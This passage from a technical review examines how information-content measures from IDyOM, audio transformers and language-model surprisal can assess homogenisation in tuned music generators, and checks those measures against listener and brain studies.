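w_L = r_L^(−b) / (r_L^(−b) + r_S^(−b)),

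and the short-term model gets the rest, w_S = 1 − w_L. The bias b controls how strongly certainty counts. At b = 0 the weights are equal, and as b grows the more certain model takes over. The merged probability is a weighted geometric mean,

P(x) = p_L(x)^(w_L) × p_S(x)^(w_S) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible notes, so that the results add up to one.

In the earlier melody, which has just reached B, the long-term model again gives C a probability of 1/2, A 1/4, and G and D 1/8 each. In this piece B has already dropped to G several times, so the short-term model gives G 0.85 and the other three notes 0.05 each. The relative entropies are 0.875 for the long-term model and 0.42 for the short-term one. The long-term model alone gives G an IC of 3 bits. With b = 1, the short-term model gets about two-thirds of the weight, and the merged IC of G is 0.65 bits. With b =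 7, it gets over 99%, and the merged IC is 0.24 bits.

A geometric mean tends to keep a note's combined probability low if either model gives it a very low probability. If one model gives a note 0.5 and the other 0.001, equal weights produce 0.022 before the final rescaling, whereas an ordinary average would produce 0.25. Pearce, Conklin and Wiggins (2004), in *Methods for Combining Statistical Models of Music*, found that the weighted geometric mean predicted melodies better than earlier ways of combining viewpoints. IDyOM therefore uses the same rule for viewpoints, merging them within each memory before it merges the memories.

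### Choices that can hide or invent homogenisation

Pearce measured how much the technical settings alone can change the results. He started with an emulation of Conklin and Witten's 1995 model and changed one setting at a time, always testing on melodies held out from training. The figures are averages over the eight collections.

| Setting | Cross-entropy (bits per note) |
|---|---|
| Emulation of the 1995 model | 2.923 |
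| Escape method C instead of B | 2.627 |
| No limit on the length of contexts | 2.556 |
| Interpolation | 2.479 |

The mean IC fell by 0.44 bits, or 15%, even though the melodies were the same. A study that scored base outputs with one configuration and tuned outputs with another could therefore report a drop of this size with no change in the music. Using the same configuration for both removes that error, but four other choices can still make the results misleading.

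The **training corpus** stands in for a listener's background. *IRIDyOM* (Bono Rosselló, Baudru and Bersini) describes a composition tool that lets musicians choose that background by training IDyOM on their own pieces. A more common choice is a broad collection of Western melodies. *An Objective Basis for Music Theory* (Potter, Wiggins and Pearce) used about 900 tonal melodies to represent typical Western musical experience. With such a corpus, a shift from unusual scales to ordinary major-key tunes would set off the false alarm described earlier.

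The human corpus can also hide homogenisation when researchers measure the IC of an output given the other outputs. They may train on human melodies first because a few hundred outputs are a small training set, but the human melodies can outweigh the patterns the outputs share. Suppose that a certain context occurs nine times in the training outputs and always leads to C. A model trained on those outputs alone gives C a probability of at least 9/10. Suppose the human corpus contains the same context 90 times, with six different continuations, and 30 of those occurrences lead to C. With both sets in training, the context's own estimate of the probability of C drops to 39/105, or 1.43 bits, before the shorter contexts add their part. Training on the outputs alone avoids this problem. Researchers who need the human corpus could instead measure how much the IC of a held-out output falls when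 the other outputs are added to the training set.

**The viewpoints.** Suppose twelve outputs are the same tune in different keys. A model that learns only from pitch will find few long contexts in eleven of them that match the twelfth, so the set will look varied. A model that learns from intervals will predict the rest of the tune well after a few notes. Contour can make a set look either too uniform or too varied. If the model predicts contour itself, a rising scale and a series of wide upward leaps count as the same melody. If it learns from contour but predicts pitch, it has to spread the probability of each "up" over many notes, so IC stays high even if the generator always returns the same tune.

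Researchers can choose viewpoints by hand, on musical grounds, or use IDyOM's automatic selection to minimise cross-entropy. The automatic method starts with no viewpoints and tries every addition or removal at each step. It keeps the change that lowers cross-entropy the most and stops when no change lowers it. Sears and colleagues ran it on 50 movements from Haydn's string quartets, with pitch, interval, contour, scale degree and all six pairings as candidates. For the first violin, interval alone gave 3.006 bits per note. Adding the pairing of scale degree with pitch reduced this to 2.765, and no further change lowered it.

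Potter and colleagues selected viewpoints separately for each piece they analysed, which makes sense when the aim is to describe one piece as well as possible. In a comparison of generators, separate selection would bias the results, because viewpoints selected on the tuned outputs would fit the patterns in those outputs and make them look more predictable. Selecting viewpoints once, on human melodies or on an equal mixture of base and tuned outputs, avoids this bias.

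The **maximum order** is the largest number of preceding notes that IDyOM uses as context. If a tuned model writes only two phrases, C–D–E–F and G–D–E–A, equally often, a maximum order of two gives F and A about 1 bit each, because both follow D–E. With a maximum order of three, the context includes the first note, which differs between the phrases, so the last note becomes almost certain. A low maximum order therefore hides the reuse of long phrases, which may be the kind of sameness that listeners notice first.

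Pearce found that limiting the context to two notes worked best for the long-term model, and to four or five for the short-term model. His collections held between about 90 and 240 melodies, and longer contexts often had no match in them. Removing the limit worked better still when combined with interpolation. His unlimited version, PPM*, starts from the shortest matching context that has had only one continuation, or from the longest matching context if no such context exists.

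Long contexts need a lot of data. If tuned pieces run to 200 notes and base pieces to 100, a high-order model trained on the same number of each will see twice as many notes from the tuned pieces. Its predictions for those pieces may improve simply because of the extra training data. Matching the total number of notes as well as the number of pieces guards against this.

**The short-term model.** Besides lowering the IC of repetitive pieces, the short-term model can hide real similarity between a generator's outputs. In the example of the two memories, the piece had already dropped from B to G several times. If the long-term model is trained on the generator's other outputs, and they all make the same drop after the generator is tuned, its probability for G might rise from 1/8 to 0.85. That would cut its IC from 3 bits to 0.23. But with b = 7 and the short-term model on, the merged IC falls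 only from 0.239 to 0.234 bits, which hides almost all the evidence of homogenisation, because repetition within the piece had already made G predictable.

Sears and colleagues switched off the short-term model because they were studying cadences, which listeners learn from many pieces over years. They also doubted that the model was realistic, since it retains everything from the start of a piece, often for several minutes, while they cite estimates of about 10 to 12 seconds for human short-term memory. Some versions of the long-term model also keep learning during the test piece, so researchers need to disable that learning too.

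### Three implementations

The original IDyOM is written in Lisp, which few music researchers now use. It remains the reference version, and the Py2lispIDyOM package lets people run it from Python. Two teams have also rewritten the model in Python, with different aims.

In *IDyOMpy*, Marion, Gao and colleagues (2024) set out to improve the model as well as translate it. Instead of using PPM, they combine predictions from different context lengths with an average that gives more weight to the more certain ones, though PPM remains an option. They also merge the long-term and short-term models by an arithmetic mean, with b = 1. The new method predicted unseen melodies better than the Lisp version on all three collections they tried: Bach chorales, songs from the Chinese region of Shanxi, and a large set of Western folk melodies.

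The versions of IDyOM that predicted music better were not better at telling two repertoires apart. Marion and colleagues repeated Pearce's two-culture comparison with the Bach chorales and the Shanxi songs, and divided the average distance between the two groups of pieces by the average spread within each group. The Lisp version scored 2.86, IDyOMpy with PPM 1.99, and the two versions with the new averaging method 1.44 and 1.62. The version with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore not be the best choice for comparing base and tuned repertoires, since that comparison depends on telling two sets of music apart.

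The outputs also differ note by note. Across the Bach chorales, Marion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between the ICs from IDyOMpy and the Lisp version, and only 0.31 between the entropies. A correlation of 0.7 means that the two programs often assign high IC to different notes, so their results are not interchangeable. Subtracting base from tuned results would cancel a constant offset between the programs, but not necessarily these differences.

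Bono Rosselló aimed to make GraphIDyOM, released in July 2026, a faithful copy of the Lisp version of IDyOM. It uses the same arithmetic but stores its counts as networks, in which each node is a context and each link gives a continuation and its count. To check the copy, he ran both programs on 185 Bach chorale melodies with five-fold cross-validation, testing each fifth of the melodies after training on the rest. He compared 9,227 notes for each of 12 configurations, which included pitch, duration, interval, contour and combinations of viewpoints. Both programs used a maximum order of 5, escape method C in the long-term model and AX in the short-term model, and geometric merging with b = 7.

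The mean difference in IC between GraphIDyOM and the Lisp version was below 0.003 bits in every configuration, and the correlations were at least .9997. IDyOMpy, with its PPM option switched on, differed from the Lisp version by an average of 1.41 bits per note for pitch, with a correlation of .72. Part of that gap may come from settings that users cannot match in IDyOMpy. GraphIDyOM agrees with the Lisp version closely enough that a difference of 0.1 bits between two generators would not be an artefact of the translation, at least for settings like those tested. The comparison covers one repertoire and a fixed maximum order, so anyone who wants to use unlimited contexts should repeat it first.

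Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. After training on 150 chorales, GraphIDyOM took about 0.8 milliseconds per note at a maximum order of 5, compared with about 44 for IDyOMpy. The Lisp version of IDyOM was faster than both. At GraphIDyOM's rate, scoring 1,000 melodies of 50 notes takes about 40 seconds. Leave-one-out testing would add to this because it trains a new model for every piece, but five- or ten-fold cross-validation needs only five or ten models.

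GraphIDyOM can also report what each memory predicted for each note and how much weight each prediction received. If IC falls at the ends of phrases in a tuned model's outputs, researchers can check whether the long-term model, trained on the other outputs, learned a shared cadence or the short-term model picked up a repetition within the piece.

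## Expectation models for polyphonic music, audio and text

IDyOM models single melodic lines, but most generators produce piano music with several notes at once, finished recordings or text. To score these outputs, researchers usually replace IDyOM's counts with a neural network that predicts what comes next. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* describes count-based models as open to inspection but limited by a short context and often by too little data. It describes networks such as transformers, the design behind most language models, as able to learn longer patterns but harder to interpret.

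Large networks are also harder to use in homogenisation research because a few hundred outputs, though enough for IDyOM to learn from, are too few to train a large network from scratch. To measure an output's IC given the other outputs, researchers would have to take a network already trained on other music and either train it further on those outputs or place them in its context.

### Polyphonic scores

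An early workaround was to run IDyOM separately on the melody and the harmony. *What were you expecting?* (2017) took this approach, describing each chord by its intervals above the bass, and used expectation to predict how pianists perform classical pieces. This method detects an unusual chord under an ordinary melody, but not which inner voice moved to produce it.

*Controlling Surprisal in Music Generation via Information Content Curve Matching* (Bjare, Lattner and Widmer, 2024) uses a transformer trained on about 12,000 piano performances. The model represents each note with four tokens, for pitch, loudness, duration and the time until the next note. Chords need no special treatment because their notes are zero seconds apart.

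Performed notes arrive at irregular times, so the tenth note might come after two seconds in one piece and after five in another. To compare pieces at the same moment, the team defined the instantaneous information content (IIC), a weighted sum of the ICs of recent events:

IIC(t) = Σ w(t − tᵢ) × ICᵢ,

where tᵢ is the time of event i. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight w(s) is cos²(πs/4) for events up to two seconds old and zero for older ones. Suppose that notes of 2, 6 and 1 bits began 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds ago. Their weights are about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, so the IIC is about 4.1. If no new note arrives, it falls to 1.4 half a second later.

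The IIC includes only pitch and timing, scaled to have equal importance on average. The IC of a time gap takes effect when the next note starts, because a listener learns the gap's length only then.

Bjare and colleagues compared the IIC with three measures of complexity in performances of 36 Mozart sonata movements. For harmony they used tonal tension, which is high when a one-second segment contains pitches far apart on the circle of fifths. For rhythm they used the entropy of the gaps between notes in each bar, and they also measured the number of notes per second. All three measures correlated moderately to highly with the IIC near the start of a performance, and the correlations declined as the model had more of the piece to learn from. For rhythm, the correlation was significant only when the IIC was calculated from timing alone.

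The strongest correlation was with the number of notes, partly because the IIC is a sum. Ten notes of 1 bit, spread over two seconds, give a higher IIC than two notes of 3 bits. If tuning made a generator's textures busier, the IIC could rise even though each note had become easier to predict. Researchers would therefore also need the mean IC per note.

Tonal tension also correlated with the IC of timing. The team suggests that an unfamiliar harmony makes the network's predictions less certain for every kind of token. In IDyOM, an analyst can choose viewpoints that separate pitch from rhythm, whereas a transformer's timing IC may also reflect the harmony.

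The team also asked 29 people, most with over five years of musical training, to match short piano passages to IIC curves. With generated passages and five curves to choose from, their F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken choices, was 0.52, against 0.2 for guessing. With real music and two curves, it was 0.71, against 0.5 for guessing, but that test used only 21 excerpts. The generated passages were easier to match than they might have been, because the team had picked those that followed their target curves most closely.

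### Audio frames

A score leaves out timbre, production and most of the singing, which may be where songs generated as audio resemble one another. The first attempts to obtain IC from recordings relied on features researchers chose in advance. In *Deep Generative Models of Music Expectation*, Lizé Masclef and Keller (2023) avoided this by using a diffusion model trained on spectrograms to calculate an approximate probability for a five-second clip. They cut longer excerpts into five-second blocks and added up the results.

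The method treats each block as a whole, so there is no next event to predict, and it counts a chorus that returns in a later block as new. The team tested it on 57 excerpts that 44 listeners had rated for liking. It explained 6.2% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 24.0% for IDyOM.

In *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio*, Bjare, Cantisani and colleagues (2025) took the order of events into account. They first compressed each recording with Music2Latent, an autoencoder. This is a network that reduces sound to frames of 64 numbers, about 11 per second, and can rebuild the sound from them. They then trained a transformer on 17,730 popular songs to predict each frame from the earlier ones, with a context of up to seven minutes.

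Because the 64 numbers vary continuously, the transformer outputs a probability density for the next frame instead of a probability. IC is still minus the logarithm of this value, but a density can exceed 1, so the IC of a frame can be negative. The team tested the model on its own collection and on songs from two public datasets. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| | Own collection | MUSDB18 | MedleyDB |
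|---|---|---|---|
| Change in IC when a section returns | −1.30 | −0.15* | 0.03* |
| Change when a new type of section starts | 3.46 | 2.33 | 1.94 |
| Change at the outro | −19.0 | −2.33* | −3.71 |
| Correlation with loudness | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with changes in timbre | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with dissonance | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with rhythmic complexity | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
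| Correlation with note density | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.14 |

IC rose at new sections in all three sets, as one would expect if composers write a chorus to contrast with the verse. The drop at repetitions was clear only in the set closest to the training data. The team notes that a returning section in a recording is rarely an exact copy.

The correlations matter more for comparing generators, because this IC depends much more on loudness and timbre than on harmony or rhythm. If tuning made a generator produce louder mixes, the IC would probably rise even if the notes stayed the same. Setting all clips to the same average loudness would remove part of this effect, but not the difference between a sparse verse and a full chorus.

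The team also tested the model on the brain activity of 20 adults who had listened to 18 sung melodies. They trained the model further on isolated vocals, then used it to compute an IC curve for each melody. A regression predicted electrical signals at the scalp from this curve and the energy of the sound. Its predictions were better than those of 100 versions with shuffled IC values (p = 0.025). Because the regression included sound energy, loudness alone does not explain the improvement, despite the correlation in the table.

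### Filtering out detail with noise

Bjare, Lattner and Widmer (2025), in *Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces*, tried to make audio IC depend less on fine details of the sound. They kept the compressed frames and the transformer, but used a small diffusion model to calculate the density of the next frame, which can be done at any stage of the noise removal. Increasing noise hides fine details before coarse structure, so at a moderate noise level the IC might still reflect pitch but no longer the fine texture of a particular trumpet's sound.

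To test this, the team synthesised 49 Irish folk tunes on five instruments and compared the audio IC at the start of each note with IDyOM's IC for that note's pitch. They did the same with 18 recorded vocal melodies. They also checked whether the IC of one tune stayed similar across instruments, and whether sharp changes in IC fell within half a second of section boundaries marked by human annotators. The first three rows below are rank correlations, and the last is an F1 score.

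| | Earlier transformer method | Diffusion, no noise | Diffusion, best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with IDyOM, synthesised tunes | −0.031 | 0.137 | 0.264 |
| Agreement with IDyOM, sung melodies | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.213 |
| Agreement between instruments | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.522 |
| Section boundaries | 0.209 | 0.205 | 0.268 |

The diffusion figures come from two variants, one for the first three rows and the other for the boundaries. Noise helped with every task, but the best level differed between tasks, and the table shows results for the level that worked best on the test itself. Researchers comparing generators should choose the noise level in advance using human music, since otherwise they could pick the one that gave the result they expected.

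The best agreement with IDyOM was 0.264, so audio IC and melodic IC are largely different quantities. This figure does not measure the model's error, because IDyOM is itself a stand-in for listeners. If a tuned generator reused one tune with new instruments each time, an audio model might miss most of the repetition that IDyOM would detect. At the best setting for boundaries, about four in five of the detected changes matched no annotated boundary, so a peak in the curve is weak evidence of a new section.

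Bjare and colleagues also found that silence has an extremely low IC, because Music2Latent compresses it into a tiny region where the density is very high. They trimmed silence from both ends of each recording and discarded the most extreme 1% of values. Silence may also have contributed to the drop of 19.0 at outros in the earlier study, as songs often fade out. A generator that pads its clips with silence would look highly predictable unless researchers trimmed them in the same way.

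Some generators can supply IC directly. *Expectation and Acoustic Neural Network Representations Enhance Music Identification from Brain Activity* (2026) used MusicGen to calculate the IC and entropy of recordings, because MusicGen had learned long-term regularities from a large body of music. MusicGen represents each moment with four codes, each with its own IC. The musical meaning of these codes is unclear, but if later research finds that they correspond to attributes such as melody or timbre, each IC could describe one attribute.

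In November 2026, the MEX benchmark gave researchers a common set of tests for such models. Bjare and colleagues describe it as testing whether IC falls with repetition, whether its peaks match section boundaries, whether pitch surprise and uncertainty from audio agree with those from scores, and whether the model predicts electrical responses in the brain. The code includes baseline models and accepts users' own data. Passing these tests would not show that a model can measure homogenisation, because none of them compares collections of pieces.

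### Surprisal in text

For text, the expectation model is a language model, and the IC of a token is its surprisal. Researchers have tested this measure far more on machine-generated text than on generated music, often to detect such text.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) introduces a detector called DivEye. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates the surprisal of every token, and DivEye reduces the sequence to nine statistics. Four ignore order: the mean, the variance, the skewness (whether rare high values stretch the distribution to one side) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are). The other five describe how surprisal changes from token to token. For surprisals of 2, 5, 3 and 3 bits, the first differences are 3, −2 and 0, and the second differences, which are the changes between those values, are −5 and 2. DivEye uses the mean and variance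 of the first differences. For the second differences, it uses the variance, the entropy and the correlation between neighbouring values. A classifier learns to separate human from machine text using these nine statistics.

On a test with many subjects and generators, DivEye's AUROC was 0.88, meaning it ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text 88% of the time. With only the four statistics that ignore order, its AUROC was 0.82. Removing the entropy of the second set of changes from the full set of statistics lowered the AUROC by 0.026, and removing the skewness lowered it by 0.024. Removing the mean lowered it by only 0.001, although the other eight statistics may carry some of the same information.

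These results support measuring the spread and order of IC in music as well as its average. One of the nine statistics, the mean change from event to event, would transfer badly. All the values between the first and last cancel out, so in music it would mostly compare the IC of the opening note with that of the final one.

Basani and Chen also tested eight versions of the language model OLMo-3. DivEye recognised 97.33% of the base model's texts as machine-made, and 100% of those from versions tuned with DPO. The difference is small, and the base model's rate left little room for a larger one. The result fits the idea that tuning makes surprisal more regular within each text, but texts that are easy to detect can still differ from one another.

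Another approach is to look for cycles, meaning rises and falls in surprisal that recur at a fixed distance. In *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched each document for cycles stronger than those in shuffled versions of the same sequence. They found them in 14.80% of real BBC news stories and 30.06% of imitations by LLaMA3-70B. Repeated phrases explained little of the difference. They suggest that language models tend to give successive paragraphs a similar structure, but warn against treating strong cycles as proof of machine authorship, since personal style or writing in a second language might also produce them. In music, metre and phrase length create cycles by design, so a comparison would need human music in the same style as a baseline.

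Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surprisal is Not a Theory* that surprisal is a quantity, and that a good fit to reading times does not explain how people process a sentence. Surprisal theory began as a claim that the effort of reading a word depends on its probability, with explicit assumptions about grammar. Many psychologists now take probabilities from dozens of language models, keep whichever fits the reading times best and treat the fit as support for the theory.

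The team compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa to show that the models are not interchangeable. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but the networks reached them through very different intermediate stages. The team also cites a popular reading-time dataset in which a release error shifted the data by one word. Researchers had repeatedly reported that surprisal predicted reading effort in this dataset, although they were matching surprisal to reading times for the wrong word.

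The objection is weaker against IC as a measure of homogenisation, because a fall in IC given the other outputs shows that the outputs have become easier to predict from one another under that model, however people process music. The objection applies fully to the claim that listeners will notice the change. It is also a reason to choose the scorer on stated musical grounds before seeing the results.

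### When the scorer resembles the generator

A neural scorer tends to assign high probability to a generator's outputs if the two networks share training data or architecture. Suppose there are eight possible cadences. One generator uses the first four equally often and another uses the other four equally often, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. A scorer trained on the same music as the first generator gives each of the first four cadences a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.05. The first generator's cadences have a mean IC of 2.3 bits and the second's 4.3 bits, although the two generators are equally varied.

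Decomposing mean IC into an entropy H and a KL divergence shows how the choice of scorer affects a comparison. B is again the base model, T the tuned model, and q a scorer unrelated to either.

| Scorer | Mean IC of base outputs | Mean IC of tuned outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each generator scores its own outputs | H(B) | H(T) |
| The base model scores both | H(B) | H(T) + KL(T‖B) |
| An independent model scores both | H(B) + KL(B‖q) | H(T) + KL(T‖q) |

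When each generator scores its own outputs, the KL terms are zero, as Franca and Tong also note for text, but the scores are of little use for predicting how anyone else would hear the music. Bjare and colleagues used one transformer both to write piano music and to measure its IC. They struggled to obtain high-IC passages because a model rarely generates passages to which it assigns low probability, so they had to make the sampling more random while leaving the scorer unchanged.

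When the base model scores both sets, the KL term is zero for the base outputs but raises the mean IC of the tuned outputs if their distribution differs from the base model's. This increase can hide a loss of variety, as it did in the earlier four-tune example when the tuned model produced only A and D. The base model's scores are more useful when combined with the tuned model's. For the tuned outputs, mean IC under the base model minus mean IC under the tuned model is KL(T‖B), which measures how far tuning moved the generator.

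An independent model does not favour either generator by construction, but its KL terms may still differ, and independence is a matter of degree. A generator and a scorer from different companies may have been trained on the same recordings. They may also use the same audio compression, which could make the generated sound easier to predict than a human recording. Ou and colleagues used the smaller LLaMA3-8B to measure the surprisal of LLaMA3-70B's news stories, so some of the extra regularity could arise because the two models are related.

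Patterns over time may be less sensitive to this problem than the mean. When Basani and Chen used the same language model to write texts and to calculate their surprisal, DivEye still recognised 96.1% to 98.8% of the machine texts, depending on the model. They report accuracy only on machine texts for that experiment, so the number of human texts DivEye would have flagged is unknown.

An IDyOM model trained only on the outputs avoids inherited preferences, since it starts with no knowledge of music. For audio, one proposal is to take an independent network, train one copy further on base outputs and another on tuned outputs, and measure how much each copy's training lowers the IC of held-out outputs from the same generator. This only partly cancels the network's initial familiarity with either style, because the IC of an output that was already easy to predict has less room to fall.

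### Bits per note, frame and token

Even with an independent scorer, results in bits per note cannot be compared directly with results in bits per audio frame. IDyOM's best pitch model in Pearce's tests needed about 2.5 bits per note, or 5 bits per second at two notes a second. The diffusion models of Bjare and colleagues needed about 0.7 bits for each of the 64 numbers in a frame, or roughly 500 bits per second. Most of those 500 bits describe details of the sound that a musical score omits, so the difference does not mean that a recording is a hundred times as surprising as its melody.

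Frame-based figures also depend on an arbitrary scale, because they are calculated from probability densities. Doubling all 64 numbers in every frame would divide each density by 2⁶⁴ and raise the IC by 64 bits per frame without changing the sound. For a related reason, Bjare and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier audio study, which used a different version of Music2Latent.

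The mean number of bits per token also depends on how a model splits its input into tokens. Language models often predict parts of words, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point out. If one model treats a word as a single token of 12 bits and another splits it into three tokens of 4 bits, both give the word the same probability, but their means are 12 and 4 bits per token. The piano transformer has the same problem because it uses four tokens per note. Adding up the bits for each note removes this ambiguity.

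Percentage changes in IC are not comparable between different scorers either. Suppose a scorer of discrete audio codes assigns 600 bits to each second of a recording, and 6 of them depend on which notes sound. If tuning halved the information in the notes, a note-based model would show a fall of 50% and the audio model a fall of 0.5%. Researchers can still compare base and tuned outputs under one scorer with one encoding, because the arbitrary scale of the frames cancels when they subtract. To compare results from different scorers, they could divide each difference by the spread of IC among the base outputs, or check whether the scorers rank the same pieces as most predictable.

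## Checking that the numbers track what listeners hear

A low IC shows only that an expectation model gave the notes a high probability. Psychologists have tested whether people also find such music predictable by scoring melodies with IDyOM and playing them to listeners. The results support treating high IC as a sign of surprise, at least for Western listeners and unaccompanied melodies. The evidence on how IC relates to liking is less consistent. Liking matters here because preference tuning trains a generator towards what people like.

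### Ratings of surprise and complexity

IDyOM can closely predict listeners' expectations about single notes. *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies in which it explained up to 83% of the variance in pitch expectations. The fit is looser for whole melodies. To choose a version of IDyOM for their own experiments, Gold and colleagues asked 24 people to rate how unexpected 52 excerpts of about 30 seconds sounded while they listened. The best predictor, mean IC weighted by note duration, explained 13% of the variance. That figure may be slightly too high, because the team used the same ratings to pick this measure from several candidates. Mean entropy, which measures uncertainty rather than surprise, did not significantly predict the ratings.

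In *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening*, Korkor, Noreika and colleagues (2025) used 20 versions of each of ten short piano melodies, the original and 19 in which a less probable pitch replaced one note. Each of 182 people heard half of the versions, rated their surprise and liking, and said whether the melody contained an error. The IC of the altered note explained 53% of the variance in average surprise. This is much higher than 13% partly because averaging over many people removes individual differences.

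In the error judgements, each additional bit multiplied the odds that a listener reported an error by 1.46. Listeners had an even chance of reporting one at 6.83 bits, a probability of about 1 in 114. That threshold was 8.58 bits in a second experiment with a partly different set of melodies, and 10.49 bits, or about 1 in 1,400, for phrases by the bebop saxophonist Charlie Parker. The same IDyOM model, trained on folk songs and chorales, scored all of them. People may tolerate more surprise in jazz, or they may know it less well and hesitate to call a note wrong. In either case, a two-bit gap between a generated hymn and a generated jazz solo may not sound the same as a two-bit gap between two hymns.

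*Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* (Albury, Bianco and colleagues, 2023) compared two collections of melodies, which is closer to comparing a base model with a tuned one. The first had 24 excerpts from the Western repertoire, with a mean IC of 6.1 bits per note, and the second had 24 simple melodies composed for experiments, with a mean of 4.5. Across all 235 listeners, each additional bit of mean IC lowered a melody's rated predictability by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But among people who heard only one collection, predictability ratings did not differ significantly between the repertoire excerpts (3.90) and the simple melodies (4.24). The difference was significant among people who heard both collections mixed together (3.85 and 4.50). Similarly, a user who hears only a tuned model's outputs might miss a drop in IC that they would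 notice if they also heard the base model's.

Most validation studies test a corpus-trained model on one melody at a time, so they don't show whether IC given the other outputs tracks what listeners hear. Albury and colleagues let IDyOM keep learning from one melody to the next, but they suspect that it was still less sensitive than their listeners to relations between melodies. The closest supporting evidence is Pearce's finding that compression distance predicts how similar people find two melodies.

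IC also predicts other judgements. *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts* (Hamilton and Pearce, 2024) cites three studies in which information-theoretic measures predicted how complex people found pitch or rhythm. In *Accounting for expressions of curiosity and enjoyment during music listening* (Omigie and Ricci, 2021), people were cued during each melody to report how curious they were about how it would continue. Curiosity rose with IC, more steeply where entropy was low. The curiosity ratings of people without training in music theory depended less on IC and more on how pleasant they found the melody. Omigie and Ricci also cite *Predictive uncertainty in auditory sequence processing* and later work, which linked high-entropy passages to feelings of uncertainty.

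### Brain recordings and musical tension

Rating scales make people think about surprise, which they may not do in ordinary listening. Brain recordings avoid this problem. In *Cortical encoding of melodic expectations in human temporal cortex*, researchers played Bach melodies to 20 people with scalp EEG electrodes and three epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They used IDyOM to calculate four values for every note, the IC and entropy of its pitch and of its starting time. They found that the temporal cortex, which processes sound, encoded these expectations.

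Galeano-Otálvaro, Martorell and colleagues, in *Neural encoding of melodic expectations in music across EEG frequency bands*, found that brain activity reflected uncertainty about a note's timing before the note began, which is when entropy should matter. They also found differences between listeners with more and less musical expertise. These studies make it less likely that IC merely predicts questionnaire answers, but they do not show how large a change in IC a listener would notice.

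One careful attempt to link IC to tension failed. In *Linking melodic expectation to expressive performance timing and perceived musical tension* (Gingras, Pearce and colleagues, 2015), 12 professional harpsichordists recorded an unmeasured prelude, a piece whose score leaves most note lengths to the player. Another 50 people, from non-musicians to harpsichordists, moved a slider as they listened to show how tense the music felt.

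The team then tested for Granger causality. One series is Granger-causal for another if adding its past values improves forecasts made from the other's own past. The players' timing was Granger-causal for the musicians' ratings (p < 0.01), but IC and entropy were not (both p > 0.31). The results were the same for the other groups. IC and entropy predicted tension modestly on their own, but once the model included timing, adding them did not improve its predictions.

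However, IC also predicted the timing. Gingras and colleagues therefore propose that the predictability of the notes influences how performers time them, which in turn influences how tense listeners feel. They studied a single piece and had no version with mechanical timing for comparison, so this explanation remains a statistical inference. Pitch IC is therefore an incomplete measure of how dramatic generated music sounds, because two renderings of the same melody have identical pitch IC but one may sound far more dramatic.

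A model of notes also omits expectations about the sound itself. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* separates expectations learned from long exposure to a style from those the acoustic signal creates over a short time. IDyOM covers only the learned kind. Audio models might cover both, but so far they have been tested on listeners less often.

### Liking and the inverted U

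The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like moderate complexity best, so a graph of liking against complexity forms an inverted U, also called the Wundt effect. According to Korkor and colleagues, a 2017 review by Anthony Chmiel and Emery Schubert found strong support for the full curve in 15 of 57 studies. In another 35, liking only rose or only fell with complexity, which would fit one side of the curve. Gold and colleagues blamed the weak support on arbitrary measures of complexity and set out to test the idea with IC.

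In their first experiment, 43 people rated how much they liked 55 excerpts of real music, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each excerpt was a single line for synthesised flute. The team discarded every trial in which a listener recognised the music. Liking followed an inverted U, with a linear coefficient of −0.21 and a quadratic coefficient of −0.09 for IC in standard deviations. If the quadratic term is the square of the standardised IC, the curve peaks about 1.2 standard deviations below the average IC (−0.21/(2 × 0.09)). These listeners preferred music that was more predictable than most of the set.

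The curvature added little: a model with only a linear term for IC explained 25.3% of the variance in liking, including differences between listeners, and the full model explained 26.3%. In a second experiment, 27 people heard 12 of the excerpts seven times each. The curve appeared again, but without a linear term, so its peak was at the average IC of those 12 excerpts. The preferred IC thus shifted with the music and the listeners, and neither experiment gives a target in bits for a generator.

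Liking may also depend on how surprise combines with uncertainty. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* describes a 2019 experiment by Cheung and colleagues, who used machine learning to calculate the surprise and uncertainty of about 80,000 chords from pop songs. Listeners got the most pleasure when they were fairly sure what was coming and the chord surprised them, or when they were unsure and the chord did not surprise them. Brain scans showed this interaction in the amygdala, the hippocampus and the auditory cortex.

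Gold and colleagues reported a related pattern in whole melodies. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, a later paper from their team, describes it as a preference for surprise under low uncertainty and for predictability under high uncertainty. The original data support only the part about high uncertainty. When entropy was high, listeners liked low-IC melodies better than medium-IC ones. When entropy was low, they liked the two about equally. They liked high-IC melodies least at both entropy levels. The interaction between IC and entropy fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

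Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, found the opposite interaction. They asked people in two large samples to choose between melodies that varied in surprise and entropy. The inverted U appeared, but its peak shifted with entropy. People preferred smaller surprises in low-entropy melodies and larger ones in high-entropy melodies.

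| Study | What listeners judged | Favoured when uncertainty was low | Favoured when uncertainty was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Single chords | Surprising chords | Unsurprising chords |
| Gold and colleagues | Whole melodies | Low or medium IC | Low IC |
| Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés | Choices between melodies | Smaller surprises | Larger surprises |

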